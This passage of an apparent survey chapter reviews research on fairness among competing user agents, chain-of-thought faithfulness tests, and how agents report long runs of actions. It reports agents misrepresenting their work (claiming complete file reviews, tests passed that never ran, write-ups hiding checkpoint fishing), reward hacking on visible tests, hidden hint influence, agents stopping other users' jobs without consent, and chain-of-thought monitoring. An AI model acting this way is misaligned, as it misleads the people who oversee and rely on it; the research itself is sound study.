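| Equal influence | 2/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Equal results | 1/2, 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
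| Greatest total | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Caiata and colleagues prove that in some problems no policy can achieve both equal influence and equal results, and that in some no policy can achieve both equal influence and the greatest total. The conflict was small on average across 7,776 artificial problems, where their equal-influence policies achieved 97% of the greatest possible total and scored 0.98 out of 1 for equality of results. But unequal results can still score high on this measure. In the restaurant example, equal influence would score 0.93 even though one person gets half as much as the others.

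A stronger objection is that the definition ignores second choices. Suppose one person values restaurant A at 1 and restaurant B at 0.99, while another values A at 0 and B at 1. Always choosing B gives them 0.99 and 1. Equal influence requires choosing each restaurant half the time, which gives them 0.995 and 0.5, so the second person loses half of their reward while the first gains only 0.005. Caiata and colleagues accept such losses because they value representation for its own sake. They cite a woman who was angry after a court dismissed her traffic ticket, because the judge had not listened to her evidence. But she wanted a hearing, which doesn't require control over a fixed share of the decisions.

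### One agent for each user or one for everyone

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people with competing requests each have their own agent. In 77 scenarios, they compared these teams of agents with a single coordinator that served everyone. The study concerns shared resources, not protected groups. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

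| Shared resource | Measure of success | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running AI jobs | Share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% |
| Full clinic calendar, with details arriving over several calls | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.6% | 70.2% |

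In a fourth setting, groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

A poor total isn't necessarily unfair, since everyone may lose equally. The budget setting suggests that a high total isn't necessarily fair either. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more value than other runs of the same scenario, but the users whose jobs were stopped would still have reason to complain.

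The researchers also measured how evenly the users did, with an index that Raj Jain and colleagues proposed in 1984. If xᵢ is the result for user i and there are n users, the index is

(Σ xᵢ)² / (n · Σ xᵢ²)

The evenness score equals 1 when all users do equally well and 1/n when one of n users gets everything. With four users, it is 0.5 if two do equally well and two get nothing. Opus 5 produced more even results than Sonnet 5 or the GPT models. But an even result isn't always fair, because a user with an urgent deadline may have a better claim to the budget than one who is only experimenting.

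The special requests are a clearer case of unfairness. Some concerned safety, such as a user who had to eat early because of a medication schedule. The request reached the agent that placed the order in 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order, but it entered that agent's context window in time in only 47% to 67%. Many users therefore went unheard even though they had an agent representing them. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed Opus 5 runs with a rule that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. The request succeeded in 73.1% of these reruns, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the rule. The rule gives people the kind of hearing the woman in traffic court wanted, without dividing control of the decision.

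The results don't show that everyone should share one agent. In the clinic, better instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate across all scenarios from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The coordinator did not receive those instructions in this comparison, so it might have improved too.

### When some people have better agents

In these experiments, everyone in a team had an agent of the same quality. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) examines the disparities that may arise when people differ in their access to agents, or in the quality or number of agents they have. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites early evidence that when agents negotiate, the weaker one predictably loses.

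Whether that is unfair depends on what should decide the outcome. A clinic should give its urgent appointments to the patients who need them most, and an employer should choose the most qualified applicants. If two applicants are equally qualified, individual fairness requires that they have the same chance, regardless of their names or which agents wrote their applications. Buyers and sellers of used cars, however, expect the price to depend partly on how well they bargain. A better agent gives its owner the same kind of advantage there that skilled hagglers have always had.

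That defence weakens as deals accumulate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that inequities from the use of agents are likely to compound. Someone who saves money through a good agent can buy a better one, so a series of acceptable deals could still leave other people permanently behind. The same paper notes that agents may work less well in some languages. This would disadvantage people by national origin, so the problem would concern protected groups as well as fair division.

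One proposed remedy is a basic agent for everyone. This would help people who have none, but people with better agents would still have an advantage. Another is to let agents deal only with others of similar ability. This might work between two private buyers, but it would do little for Ines, who can't refuse to deal with an employer just because its assistant is more capable than hers. Restricting good agents could also do harm. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* argues that agents could greatly reduce online platforms' power over their users.

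In hiring, the employer is in the best position to act. It can ask all applicants the same factual questions and give no credit for polished writing unless the job requires it. It can also adapt the name-swapping test by having a weak agent and a strong one write applications from the same facts about the same person. If the strong agent's applications get more interviews, the screener is favoring applicants who have stronger agents.

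## What an explanation must be faithful to

If applications written by strong agents do get more interviews, the company will want to know why, and the easiest step is to ask the assistant. Its answer is useful only if it is faithful to the process that produced the result. Nobody can simply look up that process, so researchers since Jacovi and Goldberg have tried to define more precisely what an explanation must match.

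Their proposals differ on a problem about a triangle. Someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. The third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a false hint to the prompt that the three sides add up to 32 cm. The model works out the third side correctly, but copies the false sum into its last step and answers 32 without mentioning that the number came from the prompt.

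### A correct causal account

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal account of the computation behind an output. The account may be simplified, but it has to include every important cause. They divide this definition into four criteria. The verdicts below assume that the model copied the sum rather than adding the numbers itself.

| Criterion | What it requires | The triangle |
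|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Changing a stated step can change the answer | Fails for the work on the third side, which made no difference to the 32 |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | Fails, because it comes from the hint |
| Completeness | The explanation gives every critical cause | Fails, because it leaves out the hint |
| Soundness | The steps are correct reasoning | Fails, because the sides add up to 30 |

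They call the four criteria jointly necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly. The second statement is more convincing, because if there had been no hint and the model had added wrongly, "I added the sides and got 32" would be an accurate report of a mistake.

An explanation can also fail when the answer is right. Suppose the model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then uses 13 cm in the sum without comment and answers 30. The stated steps would give 33, so something outside the text must have corrected the error. In a milder case that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table of approximate sums, but when asked, it described only the schoolbook method of carrying digits.

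The main objection to this definition is that researchers can seldom check whether an explanation meets it. Tracing a model's internal computation takes considerable resources, works poorly on large models and usually covers one short answer at a time. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) relied on expert readers instead. Two experts labelled 1,183 reasoning texts from four models, looking for signs of unfaithfulness such as skipped steps or arguments built backwards from the answer. They judged 185 texts with correct answers to be unfaithful and 189 with wrong answers to be faithful, so a correct answer is a poor guide to faithfulness. The experts agreed closely, though only after discussing their disagreements and discarding the cases they couldn't settle. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, moreover, such judgements measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

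Many researchers skip the check. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, and 217 of them relied on the chain of thought as an account of what the model had done. Among the papers on medicine, 14 of 35 did.

### Tests with planted hints

The most common test needs no access to the model's internals. Researchers ask the model the same question with and without a hint, keep the cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning text mentions the hint. The triangle example fails this test because the answer changes from 30 to 32 and the reasoning text doesn't explain the change.

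Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they arranged the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions, and accuracy fell by up to 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning instead of the prompt, by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint to test newer models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answers about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

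*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended that test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions and 41,832 runs. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) ran 9,154 trials on 11 models, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer.

| Test | Models | Runs counted | Hint mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 | The hint changed the answer | 25% and 39% |
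| Young | 12 open-weight models | The hint changed the answer | 39.7% to 89.9%, depending on the model |
| Mehta | 11 models | Every run with a hint | 20.7% overall |

Mehta's figure isn't comparable with the others because it includes cases where the model ignored the hint and worked out the right answer. Those cases count as failures to mention the hint, even though the hint had no influence to report.

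How often a model mentions a hint depends on the kind of hint as well as the model. In Young's tests, models mentioned a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time and hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5%. The measured rate also depends on the scoring method. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Young also found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, and suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is shorter and leaves out most of the reasoning.

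Mehta also tried to get models to report hints more often. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Telling them to look for hints and report any they found raised the reporting rate to 100%, but it lowered accuracy by 15.9 points, and models also reported hints in 68.2% of runs that had none. Some of those false reports may be scoring errors, because the scoring looked for words such as "hint" and "tag" and would count "I see no hints" as a report.

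After each run, Mehta asked the model whether it had noticed any hints, and it said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see hints and choose not to report them. But the question mentioned hints and suggested answers, and a model rereading the prompt could find a hint that had not affected its first response.

### Omissions and false statements

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that hint tests count incomplete explanations as false. A model's computation follows many paths at once, so a few sentences must leave most of it out, but the steps they include may still have helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava think a hint test measures whether an explanation mentions one known influence, which is useful to know but is not the same as faithfulness.

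They first reproduced the discouraging result. With three small models and three sets of questions, at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. They then ran two more tests on the explanations that failed. In the first, they replaced the whole reasoning text with three dots. This changed the answer for more than 20% of the explanations in many settings, and for 60% in one. In the second, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the explanations they could test contained a step whose forgetting changed the answer.

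Their second argument is that a model may mention the hint if it gets more chances. They sampled 128 responses to each question. If n of the responses adopt the hinted answer and c of those mention the hint, the chance that a random selection of k includes at least one mention is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 20 of 100 responses mention the hint, one response does so with probability 20%, but a selection of five includes a mention with probability 68%. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% with 16 responses, and the other two small models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or marked by black squares, extra responses hardly helped any of the three.

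Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign of incompleteness, and the difference between kinds of hint as evidence that the rise isn't luck. The second inference is weak, because different rates of chance mentions would also produce a steep curve for one kind of hint and a flat one for another. If each response independently has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses will mention it about 81% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, that falls to less than 2%. A user also normally sees only one response, not 16.

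The third argument is the strongest. It separates the influence that a hint has directly from the influence it has through the reasoning text. For the triangle, let p be the probability that the model answers 32, let x be the plain question and x′ the question with the hint, and let c and c′ be the reasoning that the model writes for each. Then, averaging over many such questions,

direct effect = E[p(x′, c) − p(x, c)]

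indirect effect = E[p(x, c′) − p(x, c)]

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers take reasoning the model wrote after seeing the hint and place it after the same question with the hint removed. If this makes the model more likely to answer 32, the text carries the hint's influence. With the professor's opinion as the hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, even though the texts did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore influenced the answer and did not just justify one the model had already chosen.

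Some of this evidence depends on a language model that was unreliable at detecting mentions of the hint. It agreed with people 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first set of tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

They are right that a missing mention doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. In the triangle problem, the model may have used Pythagoras's theorem to find the third side. But leaving out the hint is more than ordinary compression, because the hint is why the model answered 32 instead of 30. The indirect effect doesn't change this, since a reader who sees "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" learns that the model used a wrong sum, but not where the error came from.

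The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues ask an explanation to list only the critical causes, not every operation, and they accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. A reasonable compromise is to count an omission against an explanation when removing the omitted factor would have changed the answer.

### Correct steps and steps that matter

In ordinary language models, researchers don't know which reasoning a model should have learned. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, avoided that problem by training very small models on arithmetic alone. Each example has a question, one reasoning step and an answer, such as

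2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 and not −1 because the numbers wrap around at 97, as hours do at 12.

Faithfulness can be defined by consistency or by intervention. Under the consistency definition, the written step and the answer must both be correct. Under the intervention definition, the answer must also follow from the step after someone edits it. If a tester replaces 18 with 50 in the step, a model that uses the step will answer 31, while a model that works directly from the question will still answer 96. Both models give the same step and answer before the edit, so checking consistency alone can't show whether a model uses its written step.

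Under the consistency definition, the triangle explanation is unfaithful because the sum is wrong. But an explanation from a model that really did add and made a mistake would also count as unfaithful, and if the hint had given the correct perimeter, an explanation would count as faithful even if the model had copied the hint and presented a calculation it hadn't used. Intervention is a better test, though the result depends on what the tester changes. If the tester changes the 13 in the last sum to 20, a model that adds will answer 37 and a model that copies the hint will answer 32. If the tester instead changes the 32 at the end of that line to 35, even the copying model may answer 35, because it reads the number off its own last line.

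The experiments also suggest that unfaithful reasoning can arise without any pressure to hide something. The researchers put random errors into 1% of the questions and 10% of the reasoning steps. The models first learned to follow the written step, then became very uncertain whenever it disagreed with the question, and finally ignored it because the question was more reliable. When the steps contained few enough errors, the models kept using them, probably because finishing one operation is easier to learn than the shortcut of doing two at once. When the researchers made that shortcut harder, the models kept using the steps at higher error rates. These models have only three layers and write a single step, so the results are weak evidence about large models.

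Interventions on large models are harder to interpret. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may change only because the edited step is unlike anything the model would write. The answer may also stay the same even though the original step mattered. If a tester deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from an explanation of why √144 is 12, a model will probably still answer 12. It may never have used the step, or it may have reached the answer another way once the step was gone.

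### Information that passes through the reasoning

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, wanted a test that works on any task without a planted hint. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer. In faithful reasoning, whatever the answer takes from the prompt should pass through the chain of thought. That requires three things:

- sufficiency: H(A | C) is low
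- completeness: I(P; A | C) ≈ 0
- necessity: A depends causally on C

H(A | C) is how uncertain someone still is about the answer after reading the reasoning. I(P; A | C) is how much reading the prompt as well would reduce that uncertainty.

If the reasoning about the triangle ended with "= 30" and the model still answered 32, the reasoning would fail the completeness test, because only the prompt could explain the answer. In the version that Barez and colleagues describe, however, the false sum appears in the reasoning. That text then determines the answer without help from the prompt, and changing the 32 would probably change the answer. All three conditions can therefore hold even though the reader never learns about the hint. The definition's main weakness is that it requires the number to appear in the reasoning but not its source. Similarly, in their arithmetic experiment, Jia and colleagues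 count a hint as mentioned whenever its value appears in the text.

To measure completeness and necessity, they mainly use gradients, which show how strongly each word affects the answer. A large share of the effect from the prompt suggests a shortcut, while a large share from the reasoning suggests that the model is using it. They tested these measures on two models given hints on difficult science questions. Four other models judged that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of the cases where its answer changed, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The gradient measures and the measure of sufficiency also ranked Qwen3-8B higher, but another measure of necessity, which compares the model's answers with and without access to the reasoning, ranked it lower. Comparing only two models is a weak check, because an uninformative measure would rank them correctly half the time.

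The definition has been more useful in training. Jia and colleagues trained a small model on arithmetic questions with hints that were correct 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the hints but seldom mentioned them. In the most successful alternative, only the reasoning text contributed directly to the changes in the model's weights. The model then mentioned the hints much more often and did better when they were wrong.

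In another experiment, models had to repair faulty code and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They soon passed nearly all the visible tests, often by storing the expected outputs in a table, but only about 32% of the hidden tests. After ordinary training, their reasoning almost never revealed the trick. The alternative training made the reasoning much more likely to reveal it, though the models still cheated. The effect also carried over to a model trained on mathematics without hints. When the researchers later added wrong hints, this model followed them about as often as a normally trained one, but about 90% of the time its reasoning at least contained the hinted value. All these models had between 1 and 12 billion parameters.

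### Predicting the model's next answer

The fourth approach judges an explanation by its simulatability, or how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure this with the Normalized Simulatability Gain, or NSG. Let a₀ be the observer's accuracy without the explanation and a₁ the accuracy with it. Then

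NSG = (a₁ − a₀) / (1 − a₀)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 60% to 80%, it removes half of the errors, so the NSG is 0.5. A negative value means the explanation misleads.

In the triangle example, the explanation's effect on the observer's prediction depends on the next question. Suppose that question is about a triangle with sides of 6, 8 and 10 cm and includes a hint that the perimeter is 25 cm. An observer who saw only the first question and the answer 32 would suspect that the model copies hints, and would predict 25. The explanation, with its careful work on the third side, might persuade the observer to predict 24 instead. If the model copies the hint again, the explanation has made the prediction wrong. If the next question has no hint, the observer would predict 24 with or without the explanation.

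Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In most of the tasks, a model predicted something about a person, such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee would leave. Each pair described two real cases that differed in at most two details. Five other language models served as observers. Explanations helped the observers for every model. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors.

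This is good evidence that explanations contain real information, and it doesn't depend on tricking a model. However, about 6% to 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car would kill four men unless it swerved into four women. GPT-5.2 chose to stay on course, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve. Such reversals did not usually involve protected traits. When the task was to predict income, explanations misled observers more often if the two people differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age.

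An explanation might help just because it is sensible, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. NSG fell in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 models, it fell from 30.2% to 28.0%. The researchers reasonably conclude that models have some information about themselves that other models lack, but around nine tenths of the benefit came from information that another model could have supplied.

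Lewis-Lim and colleagues found a more serious limit when they applied the measure to three smaller models. Reading the reasoning made observers 2 to 3 percentage points less accurate when the change between two questions altered the model's answer. People most need an explanation in these cases, because they show what made the difference.

NSG also depends on how consistent the model's answers are. If a model gives different answers to the same question, no explanation can make it fully predictable. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models to reason more briefly, NSG fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the answers had become less consistent. One model kept naming glucose as the main sign of diabetes, but its answers no longer reliably followed glucose, and its NSG on that task dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

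NSG can fall even when a model's behaviour comes to match its explanations better. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to follow rules it had stated. Observers who hadn't seen the rules then predicted its behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, up from 73.0%, so the rules had less to add. If accuracy with the rules had been 85% both before and after training, NSG would have fallen from 44% to 30%. Part of the real decline may instead have occurred because the model didn't follow its rules on new questions.

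Finally, the observer may not use the explanation. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the labels that a classifier would give to texts. They chose test cases half of which the classifier got wrong, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 50%. Observers given only the task and the label names scored above 70% on several datasets, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations changed few of their predictions.

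When the researchers hid the names of the labels, the best "explanation" simply revealed them. Mayne and colleagues used a different test, with a formula that subtracts what observers can predict unaided. But an observer that ignores explanations could still make a good one look useless. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used both people and models as observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe the results as positive.

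### From one label to an open-ended answer

Nearly all these experiments end in a single label, number or multiple-choice option, so a tester can easily tell whether the answer changed. The same is true of the recruiting assistant's shortlist. Changes are harder to judge in its paragraphs for the manager and its emails to applicants, because two runs on the same file will produce different wording even if nothing important has changed.

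| Requirement | For one label | For an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| The stated reasons caused the output | Change a reason and compare labels | Carries over if the tester chooses a feature of the text to compare |
| The explanation includes every critical cause | Check the causes that testers can vary | Carries over for one feature at a time |
| The prompt adds nothing once the reasoning is known | A sensible standard for a short answer | Too strict |
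| The steps and the answer are correct | Requires a known solution | Fails where there is no single correct answer |
| The explanation helps predict related outputs | Predict the next label | Carries over for chosen features; predicting whole texts is unsolved |

Some harmless emails would fail the third requirement. When the assistant confirms Ines's new interview date, it should copy the date from her message. In its reasoning, it might note only that the new time is free and that the reply should be friendly. An observer could then learn a good deal about the email from the prompt that they couldn't learn from the reasoning, even though the assistant has hidden nothing.

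The causal definition works best of those considered, provided its demand for soundness is dropped. It requires a question about a particular feature of the answer. For example, a manager might ask why the assistant's paragraph on one candidate calls her inexperienced. If the assistant says that she has never led a project, a tester can add one she led to her CV, generate the paragraph many times and see how often it no longer calls her inexperienced. The tester can also remove a career break that the explanation didn't mention. If that makes the description disappear too, the explanation left out something important.

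Simulatability can work the same way. Mayne and colleagues regard free text as an open problem, but an observer could predict whether the assistant would call another candidate inexperienced, without predicting every word. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general form of this idea. A function φ, which somebody still has to choose, scores whether a model's outputs on a set of inputs fit its description of its own behaviour, for example 0 if they fit and −1 if they don't.

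*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) concludes that no single measure is enough for every task. For open-ended answers, causal tests and prediction complement each other. A causal test can reveal a decisive factor that the explanation omits, but only if the tester thinks to vary it. Prediction can expose a misleading explanation without anyone guessing the real cause, but a sensible explanation may score well even if another model could have written it. Either way, the result applies only to the feature of the answer that was tested. For example, Ines's lack of project experience may explain why the assistant left her off the shortlist but not why its paragraph about her sounds lukewarm.

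## Explaining long runs of actions to different readers

The recruiting assistant may take several hundred steps to draw up the shortlist. It then writes the hiring manager a short report: "I reviewed all 200 applications, chose these ten candidates for their experience running projects, and all ten now have their invitations."

That sentence makes three claims, and each can be false while the others are true.

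| Subject of the claim | How it could be false | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| What the assistant did | It opened only 140 applications | The log of its actions |
| Why it chose these ten | Notes from an earlier hiring round decided two of the places | Repeated runs without the notes |
| What the result was | Two of the invitations bounced | The company's mail server |

Older explanation methods don't explain long runs of actions well, because they score how much each input feature contributed to one prediction. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) found in *From Features to Actions* that such scores could show which kinds of behaviour were associated with success across many agent runs, but not what went wrong in a particular run. A model that checked each run's log against a list of requirements, without being told whether the task had succeeded, was better at finding what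 went wrong. Losing track of the current state was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The assistant would make that mistake if it offered Ines an interview slot it had already given to someone else.

### What the agent did

The software around a model records each tool call as it happens, so an agent's report of its actions is fairly easy to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents running on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. Every collection fitted into each model's context window. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that occurred only in that file.

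| What the agent did and reported | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Read something from every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unread and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unread and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unread and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

About four fifths of the incomplete reviews were therefore misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Reviews that disclosed they were incomplete missed the most defects, but their readers at least knew to look further. When six of the models had to delegate work to subagents, the agents read more files, but depending on the model, 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete did not disclose it.

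Smyth and colleagues made the tasks long and demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They suspect, but did not test, that training is partly responsible, because a grader who sees only the final report may prefer one that claims full coverage.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 coding sessions by real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims, and the average report referred to about one action in eleven. When another model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the report alone, it scored 0.20 out of 1. The low score partly reflects the length of the reports, since a short report has to leave most actions out. A reader who correctly recovered four of 59 actions and nothing else would score only about 0.13.

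More worryingly, the further an agent departed from the plan it had stated beforehand, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the log. If the recruiting assistant planned to check every reference but stopped after three, its report might still read as though it had checked them all. Some reports in the study stated that all tests had passed when the agent had run none. The researchers could not establish how common such false claims were, because the model they used to check them often disagreed with a human reader.

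Users have noticed agents misrepresenting their own actions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified user-reported failures and found this problem in 10.3% of the reports. One user found that one of 15 files had no working update, although the agent had reported that it did.

### What the result was

A log can show that the assistant sent ten invitations even if two applicants never received them. *CURA* (2026) compared two computer-use agents' claims about their tasks with the actual outcomes. When the stronger agent claimed to have finished a task, it was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.9% for the weaker one. However, the weaker agent declared failure 142 times. The stronger one never did, although it failed 71 of its 361 tasks, so a manager who switched to it would get better work but no warning when a task failed.

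A report can also mislead without stating anything false, because some results need interpretation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

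The models' write-ups made their research look better than it was. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a higher score by chance, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. While working, Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups described their methods in detail but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the models' research.

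The recruiting assistant could do the same on a smaller scale. Suppose the company asks it to test a new set of screening questions by measuring how often its choices match those of experienced recruiters. If the match rate varies randomly between runs, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the best of ten runs will be about 3 points above the average. A report that gives only the best run would overstate how well the questions work, even though it described that run accurately.

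### Why the agent chose a step

Neither the log nor the outcome shows why the assistant preferred one applicant to another. A tester can remove a possible cause and repeat the run, but after hundreds of steps there are many possible causes to test, and one early change can alter everything that follows. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) sets the narrower task of ranking earlier instructions, tool outputs and memories by how much they contributed to a single action. If old notes decided two places on the shortlist, a good method would rank those notes near the top. The paper proposes a benchmark for such methods because researchers have had no consistent way to compare them.

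*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that uses only the agent's log. The framework divides the user's goal into requirements. For each step, it records whether the agent acts as if a requirement is met and whether the log contains evidence that it is. Suppose one requirement is that Ines's new interview time is free. If the assistant confirms the time without opening the calendar, the framework labels the requirement "ungrounded". If the calendar shows that the time is free but the assistant keeps searching, the label is "missed external evidence". A language model then writes a plain account of these records, referring only to items in them.

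The framework produced an account for all 548 logs in a test on question-answering tasks. A model given the raw logs to summarize failed on 18.1% of them, in some cases because the log was too long. Human and automated evaluators also judged the framework's accounts more faithful to the logs. But the accounts describe what evidence an agent had, which may not be what caused its choice. The framework also counts an agent's own notes as evidence, so it might treat the requirement as supported if the assistant had written "Tuesday is free" without checking.

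### What a reader can see

To learn more about causes, a reader needs access to the model's reasoning or its internal workings. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four tiers of access.

| Tier | What the reader sees | What the step from the previous tier can lose or add |
|---|---|---|
| I | Internal activations and the causal pathways through them | |
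| II | The raw chain of thought | The text may omit or misstate what drove the answer |
| III | A summary or filtered version of the chain of thought | Doubts and corrections may disappear, and the reasoning may look more coherent than it was |
| IV | The explanation shown to the user | Clarity, company policy or persuasiveness may take priority over accuracy |

For example, the assistant might write in its chain of thought that it has seen only the first page of some CVs and that this is probably enough. A summary could shorten this to "reviewed the CVs", and the manager could then read that the assistant had carefully assessed every applicant. Li and colleagues tested only Tiers I and II, so the losses in the other two tiers are plausible but unmeasured.

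The log of actions doesn't belong in these tiers because the model doesn't write it. Even a perfect record of the assistant's reasoning wouldn't show whether an email arrived. Li and colleagues note that for an agent, the chain of evidence has to continue from reasoning to action and then to monitoring.

They also separate four properties that people tend to run together when they call a model transparent:

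- *Visibility* means that an observer has access to some form of the reasoning.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the activations encode the content of a stated step and that this encoding helps cause the output.
- *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can find a compact part of the model where an intervention changes the behaviour predictably.
- *Behavioural monitorability* means that a particular kind of monitor can detect a particular property better than a simple baseline on new cases.

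### A monitor that failed and a monitor that succeeded

In one case study, models looked for security flaws in 200 pieces of code. Simple classifiers using the activations of DeepSeek-14B detected whether its reasoning included steps such as identifying a flaw, with an AUC between 0.84 and 0.98. Classifiers that used only the text did about as well, so this doesn't show that the stated steps produced the answer. The researchers then suppressed the direction in the activations associated with identifying a flaw. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions, which is modest evidence that this part of the computation affected the answer.

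A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each of the 59 analyses was correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Their majority verdict was right in 42% of cases, while always answering "correct" would have been right in 53%. In one case, the jury accepted the model's claim that null characters in a string would cause a buffer overflow. But the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character, so the overflow can't happen that way.

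The figure of 0.42 understates how well the jury would do in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately oversampled cases that a monitor had got wrong. When the jury only had to separate correct analyses from the rest, it scored 0.66 against a baseline of 0.53, though the difference was not statistically significant. Still, two people with the same material agreed with each other much more than the jury agreed with either of them. The jury's mistakes are not evidence that the reasoning was unfaithful, because a judge with a reference answer doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer.

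The other case study added a false hint to factual questions, saying that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong option. DeepSeek-14B chose the hinted option on 112 of 398 questions, including 48 that it had answered correctly without the hint. GPT-5.4, acting as a monitor, correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases of a balanced test. Seven attempts to find a compact mechanism for the effect failed, so the monitor succeeded without anyone understanding the mechanism.

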